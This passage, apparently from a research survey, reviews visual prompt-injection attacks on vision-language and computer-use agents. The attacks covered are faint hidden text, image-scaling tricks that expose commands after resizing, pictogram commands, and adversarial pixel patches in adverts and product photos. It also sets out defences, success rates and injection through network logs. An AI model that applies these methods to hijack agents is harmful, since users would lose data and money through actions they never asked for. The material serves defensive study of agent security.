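Warnings helped a good deal on Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but hardly at all on GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 still made the call 46% of the time with the warning about tools, which described this form of attack and gave an example.

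Recompressing or resizing a screenshot blurs the attacker's line of text. Halving the resolution worked very well on GPT-5.5, which had also been the worst at following instructions in small text, and much less well on the other two models. It also blurs everything else on the screen, which is a drawback for an agent that has to read small labels.

For the last three defences, a second model extracted the text from the image, and the main model received both the extracted text and the original image. The main model could therefore still see the attacker's line in the image even when the filter had removed it from the extracted text, which may be why filtering alone had so little effect. Leaving the line in the extracted text and marking all of that text as untrusted gave the most consistent results of the seven defences, though GPT-5.5 still complied 21% of the time.

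These figures overstate how well the defences work, because the search optimised each image against a model with no defence, and Chen and colleagues did not repeat it with the defences switched on. An attacker who knew that the agent halved its screenshots could search for a line that still works after the halving. The 4% for GPT-5.5 shows that the old images stopped working, but a new search might well find images that do work.

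The placement of the images probably biases the results in the other direction. For the commercial models, Chen and colleagues put the image in the user's turn, as if the user had attached it. A computer-use agent usually receives screenshots as tool output, which developers train models to give less authority than the user's words. The researchers expect their attack to be weaker in tool output but did not test this, so the 47% may be too high for an agent reading its own screen. The protection may not be strong, however, because Ye and colleagues found that models rely more on how a text sounds than on the tags around it.

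## Text in images that the model reads and people miss

Attacks in plain view depend on nobody watching the agent. If someone will look at the image, the attacker has to hide the message from that person while keeping it legible to the model. Models can read text in colours so close to the background that people overlook it. If software shrinks the image before the model receives it, the smaller copy can show words that nobody could make out in the original. The attacker can also replace words with an arrangement of small pictures that looks like decoration to a person but that a model decodes as a command.

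### Faint text in Comet

Perplexity's Comet browser has an AI assistant that can answer questions about screenshots and operate the browser. *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (Chaikin and Sahib, October 2025) showed that hidden instructions in a webpage image could take control of the assistant. The researchers wrote the instructions in faint light blue on a yellow background. When the user took a screenshot and asked about it, Comet extracted the hidden text and passed it to the model without separating it from the user's question. The model then followed the instructions using its browser tools. Comet's code is closed, so the researchers couldn't tell whether a separate text-recognition program had read the text.

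Both work for Brave, which makes a competing browser, and their demonstration doesn't include a success rate. They reported the flaw to Perplexity on 1 October and made it public on 21 October, but they don't mention a reply or a fix. According to PPC Land's *comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*, Perplexity said it saw "no security impact" in response to a different report about Comet, which covered attacks through malicious web links. In August 2026 the security firm Zenity presented more than 20 problems in AI browsers and extensions from five companies, including Perplexity, according to Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning*. These browsers were therefore still open to attack ten months later, but this doesn't show whether the screenshot flaw had been fixed.

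Fainter text is harder for people to notice but also less effective. *Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that in tests from March 2026, the success rate was 64% with a contrast offset of 20, 52% with an offset of 15 and 18% with none. The text in these tests began by referring to objects in the picture. Without that opening, the rate at an offset of 20 was 41%. Chen and colleagues' contrast tests showed that fading the text lowers the success rate more on some models than on others.

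People can also read text that models miss. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (2026) tested models on images with two overlaid layers of text. People can separate the layers by squinting or moving back from the picture, but the models read only one. A developer who uses a vision-language model to check images for hidden text should therefore not assume its transcript is complete.

### What happens when software shrinks an image

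Suppose a program shrinks an image to a quarter of its width and a quarter of its height. Each block of 16 pixels becomes one pixel. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour resizing, keeps one pixel from the block and discards the other fifteen. If the kept pixel is black (0) and the rest are white (255), the block's average is

$$\frac{15 \times 255 + 0}{16} \approx 239,$$

which looks like a very light grey from a normal distance. The model receives 0, which is black. An attacker who knows which pixels the program keeps can draw black letters for the model by changing a sixteenth of the pixels in the area they cover. A larger reduction makes hiding easier. At 8 to 1 in each direction the attacker changes one pixel in 64, and the block averages 251.

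Bilinear resizing takes a weighted average of the four pixels nearest to the sampling point. Bicubic resizing uses the nearest sixteen but weights them unevenly. When the sampling point is in the middle of these sixteen, each of the four central pixels has a weight of about a third, and the outer twelve have small weights, some negative, that bring the total to one. Area averaging gives all sixteen the same weight.

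| Resizing method | Pixels that affect the result | Black pixels needed for a black or nearly black result | Average of the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 1 | 239 |
| Bilinear | 4 | 4 | 191 |
| Bicubic | 16, mainly 4 | 3 | 207 |
| Area averaging | 16 equally | 16 | 0 |

This trick does not work with area averaging, because the block has to look black to a person before it becomes black for the model. The figures for bilinear and bicubic resizing assume a program that does not smooth the image first. Many programs do, and in those, more of the original pixels affect the result.

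Xiao and colleagues brought the attack to wide notice at the USENIX Security conference in 2019, in a paper called *Seeing is Not Believing*, though a preprint on it, *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2017), appeared in December 2017. The targets then were image classifiers, most of which accepted only small images of a fixed size. In the standard illustration, a person sees a sheep and the classifier receives a wolf. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) writes the attacker's problem as finding a change $\Delta$ to a source image $S$ such that

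$$\lVert \mathrm{scale}(S + \Delta) - T \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon,$$

while $S + \Delta$ still looks like $S$. Here $T$ is the small image that the attacker wants the model to receive, and no pixel of the shrunken copy may differ from it by more than $\epsilon$. With a classifier, the attacker could gain only a wrong label. When the model follows written instructions and has tools, $T$ can be a picture of a sentence.

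### Trail of Bits' tests on production systems

In August 2025 the security company Trail of Bits published *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, which describes successful attacks of this kind on products people were using. The targets were six Google interfaces or services (Gemini's command-line tool, website and programming interface, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Vertex AI with Gemini behind it) and Genspark, an AI agent from another company.

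The attack on the command-line tool did the most damage. A user uploaded an ordinary-looking image, the software shrank it, and the smaller copy contained instructions. Gemini followed them and used Zapier, a service that connects applications, to email data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker. The theft also depended on the default Zapier configuration that Trail of Bits used, which approved every tool call without asking the user.

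The user could not have noticed, because the command-line tool showed no preview. Vertex AI Studio showed the image, but at full resolution, so a careful user would have inspected a different version from the one the model read.

Trail of Bits first had to work out how each product resized images. Libraries implement the same resizing method with different smoothing and alignment, so an image made for one may not work on another. Trail of Bits sent test patterns such as checkerboards and concentric circles through each system and identified the method from the distortions. This takes some effort, but only once per product, and Trail of Bits released a tool that generates the attack images.

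Trail of Bits gave no success rates and reported no response or fix from Google or Genspark. Its tests show that the attack was possible on those products in the summer of 2025, but not how often it worked or whether it still does. The company took the work further at the Black Hat Europe conference later that year. The conference's *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025) announced a talk that would also cover audio and dithering, a technique for imitating colours with patterns of dots.

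### How often it works

*Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) reports success rates for an attack on one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The attack software altered large images and repeatedly adjusted them based on the model's replies. It succeeded in 87 of 100 trials with one search method and 91 of 100 with another. These numbers deserve little weight because the trials used only 20 images, the abstract gives a different figure (84.5%), and the researchers seem to have counted any unintended answer as a success. They call the changes imperceptible, but the largest was about 56 steps on the 255-step brightness scale, which most people would see.

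Zhao, Ji and colleagues ran a better test in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (November 2026). Rather than target particular pixels, they used an image generator to make busy scenes, such as woven fabric, dense leaves or reptile scales, in which broad areas of light and dark followed the shapes of letters. The texture obscures the letters at full size, but shrinking the image removes the texture and leaves the letters.

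The researchers made 300 such images, each 512 by 512 pixels, and asked four models what text they could see, first at full size and then after shrinking the images. They counted an attack only if the model missed the message at full size and recovered it from the smaller copy.

| Size of the small copy | Average success over four models |
|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 58.75% |
| 128 × 128 | 17.68% |
| 224 × 224 | 6.85% |
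| 336 × 336 | 5.60% |

At 64 by 64, the four models ranged from 54% for Gemini 3 Flash to 63% for Qwen3.5-Plus, with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in between. The researchers had selected their training examples using a different model and never adjusted the final images to these four, so the images transferred well.

The steep fall matters more for computer-use agents, because few would shrink a screenshot to an eighth of its width and leave the model unable to read the buttons. Recent Claude models take a full 1920 by 1080 screen without shrinking it. For the kettle seller from the first section, the shop and the browser also resize the photograph before the agent captures the screen, so a person can see anything this resizing reveals. Only a second reduction, between the screenshot and the model, could reveal a message to the model but not to someone watching, and the seller doesn't know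 where on the screen the photo will be or how its pixels will line up. Image-scaling attacks look more dangerous for assistants that accept large uploaded files, and Trail of Bits attacked assistants of this kind.

Zhao and colleagues also put their images on webpages and had two agents browse them. Compared with baseline images, these raised the share of cases in which the agent noticed the hidden instruction from 37% to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 13% to 30% for GPT-4o. Harmful actions rose only from 2.3% to 4.0% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 1.7% to 3.7% for GPT-4o. If each rate covers all 300 cases, that is five or six more cases per agent. When these agents noticed a hidden instruction, they usually did not obey it.

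The researchers did not test with human viewers. Their success criterion requires that a model fail to read the text at full size, and they say they do not claim people would miss it. Someone who stepped back from the screen might well see the letters.

### Pictures that stand for words

NVIDIA's *Securing Agentic AI* describes instructions made of pictures, without any text. Models shown a printer, a person waving and a globe wrote a program that prints "Hello, world". They turned a cat next to a document into `cat`, the Unix command that displays a file, and a dustbin next to a document into a command to delete one. A person who sees these pictures might not realise that they form an instruction.

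Filters often protect a model by extracting the text from an image and searching it for suspicious phrases. Here they would extract nothing, because the command isn't in words until the model writes it, so a longer list of forbidden phrases wouldn't help. The filter would have to interpret the pictures as well as the model does, and it might then be vulnerable to the same attack.

NVIDIA attributes the weakness to newer designs such as Meta's Llama 4, which process image and text together from the first layer. That is plausible, but the researchers did not test older designs for comparison. Training on visual puzzles may explain the weakness equally well; one model's visible reasoning included the heading "Deciphering image puzzles".

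The demonstrations also leave out the hardest part of an attack. They show that a model can solve a picture puzzle and turn the answer into code, but an agent shopping for a kettle would also have to notice the puzzle and prioritize the answer over the user's request. NVIDIA reported no success rates for such an attack or for the demonstrations. It recommends checking actions such as running code or deleting a file before the model takes them, because the command is explicit by then, however it arrived.

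### Previews, averaging and checks at several sizes

Trail of Bits recommends that developers limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking images. This removes the gap that the attack needs, as long as no later step, including the model's own image processor, shrinks the image. None of these studies tested this as a defence, though the attack's low success at 336 by 336 pixels suggests it would help. Larger images use more tokens, so developers have a reason to keep shrinking them.

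If software must shrink an image, Trail of Bits recommends showing the user the exact copy the model will receive. This defense is also untested. It would probably have exposed the calendar attack, where the user handled a single image. It would help much less when an agent takes dozens of screenshots unattended, and it would not help users notice faint text, which is just as faint in the preview.

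Zhao and colleagues tested several averaging filters on a separate set of 100 images, with the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the target. They then tested their own detector, ScaleGuard, which extracts text from the full-size image and from nine smaller copies, made at three sizes with three resizing methods. It rejects the image if words missing at full size appear consistently in the smaller copies.

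| Defence | Attack success without it | Attack success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Area averaging | 68% | 67% |
| Median filter | 68% | 67% |
| JPEG compression, then area averaging | 68% | 69% |
| Gaussian blur | 68% | 67% |
| Random masking | 68% | 68% |
| ScaleGuard | 61.4% | 24.3% |
| ScaleGuard, adaptive attack | 42.5% | 15.0% |

Area averaging stops the older attack, which hides a message in a few pixels that the resizer weights heavily, but it made no difference against Zhao and colleagues' images. Their messages are in broad areas of light and dark, which averaging preserves while it smooths away the texture that hid them.

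ScaleGuard helped, but it rejected only 28 of 70 attack images. For the adaptive test, the researchers retrained their generator on eight images that had evaded ScaleGuard, whose rejection rate then fell from 40% to 27.5%. They ran only one round of retraining, and a persistent attacker would run more. The success rates also depend heavily on the judge, and many of the original successes were evidently partial readings of the hidden message. Under a stricter judge that required an exact match, the success rate was only 15.7% without any defence and 5.7% with ScaleGuard.

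ScaleGuard rejected none of 70 harmless images, but that result is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of about 4%. Even at 1%, an agent that takes 50 screenshots per task would get at least one false alarm in roughly 40% of its tasks, if the errors were independent. Each image needs ten rounds of text extraction, and the researchers did not report how long that takes. ScaleGuard looks for disagreement between different sizes of the same image, so it isn't designed to reject faint text that a model can read at full size, or a picture of a cat beside a document.

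## Pixel patterns optimised to control the model

The attacks in the last two sections all use meaningful content, such as a line of text, an icon or a picture puzzle. An attacker who has the model's weights can instead use an adversarial perturbation, the calculated pixel change introduced in the first section, which doesn't need to mean anything. To a person, the altered photograph looks much the same, perhaps slightly grainy. A perturbation confined to one region of the screen, such as an advert or a product photo, is called an adversarial patch. Like the picture puzzles, it contains no text for a filter to extract.

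### The optimisation problem

In the notation of the first section, $I$ is a screenshot, $b$ the user's task, $h$ the history so far and $M$ the model. The attacker looks for a pattern of pixel changes $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{I,\,b}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(M(q(I+\delta),\,b,\,h),\ y^*\big)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon,\quad \delta=0\ \text{outside}\ R.$$

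The target $y^*$ is the text that the attacker wants the model to write, and $q$ is the resizing that the screenshot goes through on its way to the model. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how unlikely the model finds the target:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_j \log P\big(y^*_j \mid y^*_{<j},\ q(I+\delta),\ b,\ h\big).$$

Each term is the probability of one target token, given the tokens before it and the rest of the model's input. If the model were certain to write the target, the loss would be zero.

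$R$ is the region that the attacker controls. The pixel budget $\epsilon$ is the most that any colour value may change from the original. With a budget of 16 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, a pixel whose red value is 200 can become anything from 184 to 216. Each change is small, but a patch of 700 by 500 pixels has 1,050,000 colour values, and the attacker can move each one in whichever direction helps the attack.

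The average $\mathbb{E}$ covers a collection of screenshots and user requests. An attacker rarely knows what else will be on the screen or what the user will ask for, so they gather plausible examples and look for one pattern that works on all of them.

Attackers usually solve the problem with projected gradient descent. Their software runs the model, calculates how each pixel in the region affects the loss, adjusts the pixel values slightly to lower the loss, and reduces any change that exceeds the budget. It repeats this for hundreds or tens of thousands of steps.

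### Why an agent is harder to fool than a classifier

Researchers have fooled image classifiers in this way for more than a decade. A classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, so the attack only has to make it choose a wrong one, whereas an attack on an agent has to make it write a particular command. Chen and colleagues point out that a classifier with $K$ labels has $K$ possible outputs, while a model with a vocabulary of $N$ tokens has $N^L$ possible outputs of length $L$. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{50}$ possible outputs ten tokens long.

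The rest of the agent's software also makes the attack harder. The attacker can change only the original screen, but the model receives a resized copy, and resizing can blur the pattern. The resizing software often provides no gradients, so Aichberger and colleagues replaced it with an approximation that does, which let them calculate how each pixel on the original screen affects the model.

Element labels cause more trouble. A screen parser draws numbered boxes on the screenshot, and a box drawn over the patch would cover part of it. The pattern could also make the parser detect a button that isn't there, which would change the text the model receives. Aichberger and colleagues chose a region without any boxes and periodically checked that the parser's output hadn't changed. The output never changed, probably because their pixel changes were so small.

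The model's reply must also pass through the action parser, which keeps only text in the right format, so a reply that correctly describes the attacker's action in prose has no effect.

### Wallpapers and social media posts

Aichberger and colleagues presented Malicious Image Patches, an attack on this whole pipeline, at NeurIPS 2025. The agent they attacked came from Windows Agent Arena, a test environment for agents on Windows. A program called OmniParser labelled the screen, Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision read the result, and the agent's software ran whatever code the model wrote. They used the 11-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 Vision, an open model from 2024.

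They put the patch either in the middle of a desktop wallpaper or in the picture in a post on the social network Bluesky. In both cases it took up about a seventh of the screen. The attack aimed either to fill the computer's memory with junk or to open a pornographic website. The target text was the complete program for doing this, 33 tokens long for the first goal and 52 for the second. The researchers had found that an agent only nudged towards a goal often fails to write a working program.

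The researchers first optimised a patch for one user request and one screenshot, then optimised another across 12 requests and 12 screenshots. They tested the second patch on 12 new requests and 12 new screenshots. The table gives success rates at two temperature settings. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable token, and at temperature 1 it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities.

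| Carrier and goal | Built on one request and screen: new requests | Built on one request and screen: new screens | Built on many: new requests and screens | The same, with a different screen parser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallpaper, fill memory | 91 / 66% | 0 / 0% | 100 / 89% | 59 / 36% |
| Wallpaper, open website | 78 / 33% | 0 / 0% | 100 / 90% | 40 / 24% |
| Post, fill memory | 57 / 31% | 0 / 0% | 100 / 75% | 62 / 29% |
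| Post, open website | 100 / 46% | 0 / 0% | 100 / 84% | 98 / 71% |

The zeros show why the average in the formula matters. A patch built on a single screen stopped working altogether when the rest of the screen changed. Training on a dozen screens fixed this, but took 20,000 to 28,000 optimisation steps instead of 600 to 3,000.

The results at the two temperatures differ because the optimisation stops once the model gives every token of the target a probability above 99%. If each token were exactly at that threshold, the model would write the whole target every time at temperature 0. At temperature 1, it would write all 33 tokens correctly with probability $0.99^{33}\approx 72\%$, and all 52 with probability $0.99^{52}\approx 59\%$.

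The new screens differed little from the old ones. On the desktop, the icons moved but never covered the patch, and on Bluesky, the attacker's post was always first in the feed. The success rates count replies that exactly matched the target text, not programs that ran.

In another test, the agent started from an empty desktop with a request to summarise the latest posts on Bluesky. It took up to ten steps to reach them, and its prompt then contained a record of those steps. The researchers then put the patch on the screen. At temperature 0, the patch worked on new screens 67% of the time for the memory goal and 42% for the website goal. The attack can therefore still work during an ordinary task, but the history weakens it.

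Aichberger and colleagues also describe a worm, in which a hijacked agent reposts the image and other agents then encounter it. They leave systematic testing to future work. The image would have to survive each platform's processing of uploaded pictures, and it would spread only among agents running a model it was built for.

### From text to an altered file

In September 2026, Liu and colleagues also checked what happened on the machine. They placed patches of 700 by 500 pixels, with a budget of about 32, on two kinds of webpage, a project page on GitHub Pages and a copy of a Chinese technical blog. They tested five open models and built a separate patch on each one. They ran each model once on each of 120 cases, which combined 15 attacker goals, the two pages and four harmless user tasks.

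| Model | Target text appears | Parser accepts the action | Machine changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| All 600 cases | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

UI-TARS-1.5-7B produced the target text every time but never did any damage, because it kept clicking in the wrong place or repeating itself. EvoCUA-8B tended to keep inspecting the page instead of carrying out the attacker's command. A study that measured only the models' output would have ranked UI-TARS as the most dangerous of the five.

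Qwen3.5-4B accounts for 67 of the 122 cases in which the machine changed, and excluding it lowers the overall rate from 20.3% to 11.5% (55 of 480).

The ratios between these rates are not the chances of passing each stage, so the figures don't show that 47.0/84.5, or 56%, of the target texts became actions. Each rate uses all 600 cases as its denominator, not just the cases that passed the previous test. The first test also requires the complete target string, while the second accepts any sequence of actions that fits a template. And the paper describes the text hits in some places as offline results, from stored screenshots, and in others as part of the live runs. If they were offline, the same case could fail on the stored screenshot and succeed in the live run. Still, the fall from 84.5% to 20.3% is good evidence that much of the attack's effect disappears between the model and the machine.

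The choice of harmless tasks probably helped the attacker, because all four required the agent to open a terminal and type something, which was also the first half of every attack. Cao and colleagues found that agents follow readable injections more readily when the attacker's task resembles the user's, and the same may be true of pixel patterns. If so, the patterns would work less well during a task that doesn't involve a terminal, such as comparing kettles.

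When the attack did work, the user might not have noticed. In one run, while installing a program, the agent opened a terminal, copied a file to the attacker's folder and then went back to the installation.

Liu and colleagues also tested a patch at different positions on the page. It produced the target text in 11 of 12 trials at the position it was built for, and in none of 96 trials across eight shifted positions. The patch may have failed when moved because even a small shift changes which pixels the vision encoder groups into the same square.

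Position matters less for some other kinds of model. In *Magnetic Ads*, Navot altered adverts to fool an object detector, a program that finds buttons and search bars in a screenshot. The adverts still worked in other positions and on other pages, but failed when the screen resolution changed or the detector prepared the image slightly differently. The detector was tiny and trained on about 60 screenshots, so the result may be weak evidence about vision-language models. The sensitivity to resolution is still a practical problem for an attacker, who usually can't choose the victim's screen.

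### A photo that wins wherever it lands

A patch that works in only one position is useless to the dishonest kettle seller, because the shop can rearrange its listings. In October 2026, Han and colleagues published WebMirage, a method designed for attacks where the patch's position can change.

Their software first finds the places on a page that hold the same kind of item at about the same size, such as the positions in a grid of listings. At each step of the optimisation, it creates a new version of the page by putting the attacker's photo in one of these places, filling the others with photos of similar products and renumbering everything. The target is a click on whatever number the attacker's photo has in that version, which might be 3 in one and 14 in the next. A fixed pattern can't contain a number that keeps changing, so it presumably makes the item look like the best answer to the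 user's request and leaves the model to read off the number.

They also traced the agent's code to find which parts of the model's reply reach the browser, and optimised the pixels to produce only those. This cut the target from 88 tokens to 9.5 on average and raised the success rate from 70.4% to 91.9%.

The tests covered 2,250 tasks on 13 public websites and a simulated shop. They included only tasks on which the agent had chosen a different item when the photo was unaltered, so every success meant that the agent's choice had changed. The 91.9% is the average over four agent set-ups, compared with 17.4% for the best of three earlier methods. That method, Chameleon, trains an image to produce one fixed click command, regardless of the numbering. It is unrelated to the image-scaling attack of the same name in the previous section.

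Both averages come from page arrangements that the software used during optimisation. Han and colleagues tested new arrangements separately, with an agent called SeeAct. The table shows their results averaged over five open models.

| Type of site | WebMirage, familiar arrangements | WebMirage, new arrangements | Chameleon, new arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 93.8% | 91.0% | 5.9% |
| Accommodation | 94.4% | 91.0% | 9.0% |
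| Tutoring | 91.2% | 87.6% | 8.2% |
| Home services | 74.0% | 67.8% | 3.2% |

The attack was only slightly less effective on new arrangements. It still succeeded 80.0% of the time in a harder test with four suitable products, unfamiliar neighbours and the photo moved three places. Rewording the user's request lowered the success rate from 94.1% to 89.8%.

Home services sites were the most resistant. Han and colleagues suggest this is because the photos there are smaller, which gives the attacker fewer pixels to work with, and because users of these sites tend to ask for things a photo doesn't show, such as a babysitter with experience.

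Most hijacked agents went on to complete the transaction. With SeeAct, the agent picked the attacker's item in 90.0% of tasks and completed the purchase or booking in 86.9%. Most of the other failures came from pages that didn't load, pop-ups and login screens. When the altered item was visible but unrelated to the request, agents selected it no more than 3% of the time. This would make the attack hard to discover, since users would soon notice an agent that bought things unrelated to their requests.

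On retail sites, the average success rate rose with the pixel budget, from 73.2% at a budget of 8 to 93.8% at 16 and 98.9% at 32. A seller worried about visible grain could therefore halve the budget and still succeed most of the time.

These numbers should be treated with caution because the attacker had full access to the agent's code and the model's weights while preparing the image. Several of the models, including LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL, were already old. The researchers never uploaded an altered photo to a real shop, which would have put real customers at risk. Instead, a controlled browser swapped the image in on the test machine, so the photo skipped the compression and resizing that a shop normally applies to uploads.

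Han and colleagues tested compression and other ways of disturbing the pattern as defences. The accuracy column shows how often the agent still did its job when there was no attack.

| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 100% |
| JPEG compression at quality 75 | 75.2% | 89.3% |
| Slight blur | 82.5% | 100% |
| Random noise, up to 8 | 81.4% | 90.2% |
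| Random noise, up to 16 | 45.7% | 58.5% |

Only the strongest noise reduced the attack's success rate below 50%, and it also caused the agent to make errors about 40% of the time. The agent's accuracy without a defence is 100% because the researchers kept only tasks that it could do.

In a test on retail sites, they also replaced each item's usual label with a random six-character code. The attack's success rate fell from 93.8% to 11.7%, but accuracy fell to 15.9%. The models couldn't handle the codes, so the low attack rate is weak evidence that the defence would work with a model that could. Training a model to use random codes might restore its accuracy, but nobody knows whether the protection would remain.

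### A patch the size of an advert

In *MIRAGE*, an attack by Dai, Ma and colleagues (2026), the attacker controls a region of about 300 by 300 pixels, such as an advertising slot or a merchant's own picture. This region covers about a tenth of the area of the screenshots they used. The attack is unrelated to the study of mobile apps with the same name.

The picture is also meant to look normal, unlike many adversarial patches. An image generator redraws the advert while following the model's gradients, so part of the attack is in the content of the picture. The software then adds noise, with a budget of 16, to only the darkest 30% of the pixels, where people are least likely to see it.

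The researchers explain the attack through attention, the mechanism by which a model decides how much each piece of its input contributes to the next token. If piece $i$ of the image has a score $a_i$, its weight is

$$w_i=\frac{e^{a_i}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}.$$

The weights always add up to one, so whatever one piece gains the others lose. Suppose the screenshot becomes 1,000 pieces, 100 of them in the advert, and all have the same score. The advert then gets 10% of the attention. If the attacker can raise the scores of those 100 pieces by 5, each counts $e^5\approx148$ times as much as before, and the advert's share becomes

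$$\frac{100\times148}{100\times148+900}\approx94\%.$$

In principle, a small region can therefore outweigh the rest of the page. The algebra doesn't prove that the attack works this way inside a real model, which has many layers and many separate sets of attention weights.

On 163 tasks from a collection of real webpages, the attack made SeeAct describe the attacker's action at least 95% of the time with each of four open models. SeeAct then calls the model again, using the page's code, to turn the description into a specific click. The attack succeeded at both stages 97.2% of the time with Microsoft's Phi-4 and 95.6% with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but only 70.2% with Llama 3.2. It also worked 98.5% of the time on a browser plug-in for OpenClaw, the personal assistant discussed earlier, running on Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

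These rates are higher than WebMirage's, but the attack does less of what an attacker would want. The software started from the screenshot the agent would see, took the request and history from the dataset, and spent about an hour on each image. An advertiser wouldn't know the screenshot, request or history in advance. The closest comparison in Aichberger and colleagues' work is the patch built on one request and one screen, which worked every time on that screen and never on another. The first-stage rate also counts replies that are only close in meaning to the target. *MIRAGE* shows that an advert gives an attacker enough pixels to work with, but WebMirage is the better guide to whether one image can work on many visitors' screens.

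To test how well the pictures were disguised, Dai and colleagues showed 30 people pairs of screenshots, one with *MIRAGE* and one with another attack, and asked which looked malicious. People chose *MIRAGE* in 22 of 300 comparisons, according to the results table. But the other attacks included pop-ups and openly written commands, so this result doesn't show that *MIRAGE* would look innocent on its own.

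### Do the patterns work on other models?

All the high success rates above come from attacks on models whose weights the attacker had. To attack a closed model, the attacker would have to optimise the pattern on open ones, and researchers disagree about how often such patterns transfer.

Chen and colleagues, whose own attack uses readable text refined by black-box search, tested three gradient-based methods for comparison on six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The first method built its pattern using four CLIP models, which match images with text. The second, which they designed to give the gradient-based approach its best chance, used three small open vision-language models at once and set no limit on how much the pixels could change. Neither method ever succeeded. The third, a recent method called CoTTA, produced the exact tool call 10% of the time on Gemini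 3.1 Pro and never on the other five models. It made each model reveal a private fact at most 1% of the time.

Chen and colleagues note that the original papers on both published methods claimed success against closed models. Han and colleagues report transfer rates above 90%.

| Who tested it | What the attacker wanted | Model attacked | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aichberger and colleagues | An exact 33-token program | A close relative of the models used | Ineffective |
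| Chen and colleagues, three models at once | An exact tool call or a private fact | Six models, two of them larger relatives | 0% |
| Chen and colleagues, CoTTA | The same | The same six | 0–10% |
| Han and colleagues | A click on one item | A close relative | 81.2–93.5% |
| Han and colleagues | A click on one item | A different family | 4.5–23.8% |

The attacker's target explains a large part of the difference. When the attacker needs exact text, a pattern can fail even on a closely related model. Aichberger and colleagues built one patch on three versions of Llama 3.2, and it worked at least 92% of the time on the two for which they give results. It failed on a fourth, the 90-billion-parameter model before Meta trained it to follow instructions, even though the trained version was one of the original three. The patch made the target program only slightly more likely. Chen and colleagues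 built patterns on 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, and these did not work on the 32- and 38-billion-parameter versions.

Changing which item an agent chooses is much easier than making it produce an exact program or tool call. The agent was already about to click on a product, in the right format, so the attack only has to change which one. With an exact program or tool call, a small difference between two models at any token can ruin the result.

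The attack also transfers better between closely related models. Han and colleagues' successful pairs are successive versions or offshoots of one model, such as CogVLM and CogAgent, and they largely share the component that turns pixels into numbers. Between families the success rates fall sharply, even for a click, and some of the remaining successes may be due to chance. If a page has four suitable products and the pattern only puts the agent off its first choice, a random pick from the other three would land on the attacker's item a third of the time, which is higher than any of the cross-family rates.

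The patterns did make the attacker's command more likely for every cross-family pair of models. In the best case, from LLaVA-1.5 to OpenFlamingo, the average loss per token fell from 1.305 to 0.392, which raises the probability of a typical token of the command from $e^{-1.305}\approx27\%$ to $e^{-0.392}\approx68\%$. The agent still clicked the attacker's item only 23.8% of the time, because the correct item often remained the more likely choice.

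Differences in access explain the rest of the variation in results. For comparison, both teams tested variants of an attack from an earlier project by Wu and colleagues. Han and colleagues, who had the model's weights and wanted to cause a click, got success rates of 9% to 16% with their variant. Chen and colleagues got zero with theirs, which is compatible with that result because they had no weights and wanted exact output.

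The effect of the models' age is harder to isolate. Han and colleagues measured transfer among open models that have mostly been superseded, while Chen and colleagues attacked some of the strongest models of 2026. Neither team tested the attack that matters most to a shopper, in which a pattern built on open models is designed only to change which product a current closed model chooses. The cross-family results suggest that this would rarely work, but a seller who pays nothing for a failed attempt might be content with a few extra sales in a hundred.

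For now, these pixel patterns mainly endanger people who run agents on open models. Modifying the model offers little protection, since the image Han and colleagues made for CogVLM worked 93.5% of the time on CogAgent, a modified version of CogVLM. An attacker targeting a closed model would do better to put readable text on the screen, since Chen and colleagues' text transferred from one closed model to another.

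## Packet captures and network logs

Readable text can also reach an agent without appearing on a screen. Agents that investigate break-ins or keep networks running read packet captures and the request logs of servers and cloud services, both of which contain text that strangers wrote.

### From a packet to the model's prompt

*An LLM-Powered AI Agent Framework for Holistic IoT Traffic Interpretation* (Worae and Mastorakis, 2025) describes Revelation, a system that converts captures from networks of sensors, smart-home hubs and similar devices into text. Zeek, an open-source traffic analyser, reconstructs the exchanges in the capture and writes a log for each protocol. TShark, the command-line version of the packet viewer Wireshark, exports the fields of every packet. Another program groups the packets into flows (conversations between two endpoints) and summarises each flow. Revelation splits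 all this text into passages and indexes them. When an analyst asks a question, the agent searches the index, and the best matches go into its prompt.

Revelation removes bytes that mean little to a reader, such as raw segment data. It keeps the domain names that devices looked up and the paths in web requests, both of which the sender chose.

Suppose someone probes the kettle shop's website for weaknesses. Web requests normally include a User-Agent header, which names the visitor's browser, but the sender can put any text there. If the traffic is unencrypted, a tool such as Zeek copies that text from the packet into a log. If the traffic is encrypted, the header is unreadable in the capture, but the shop's server decrypts the request and may write the header to its own log. When an agent later searches for unusual requests and retrieves the log entry, the sender's text enters the prompt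 alongside the analyst's question.

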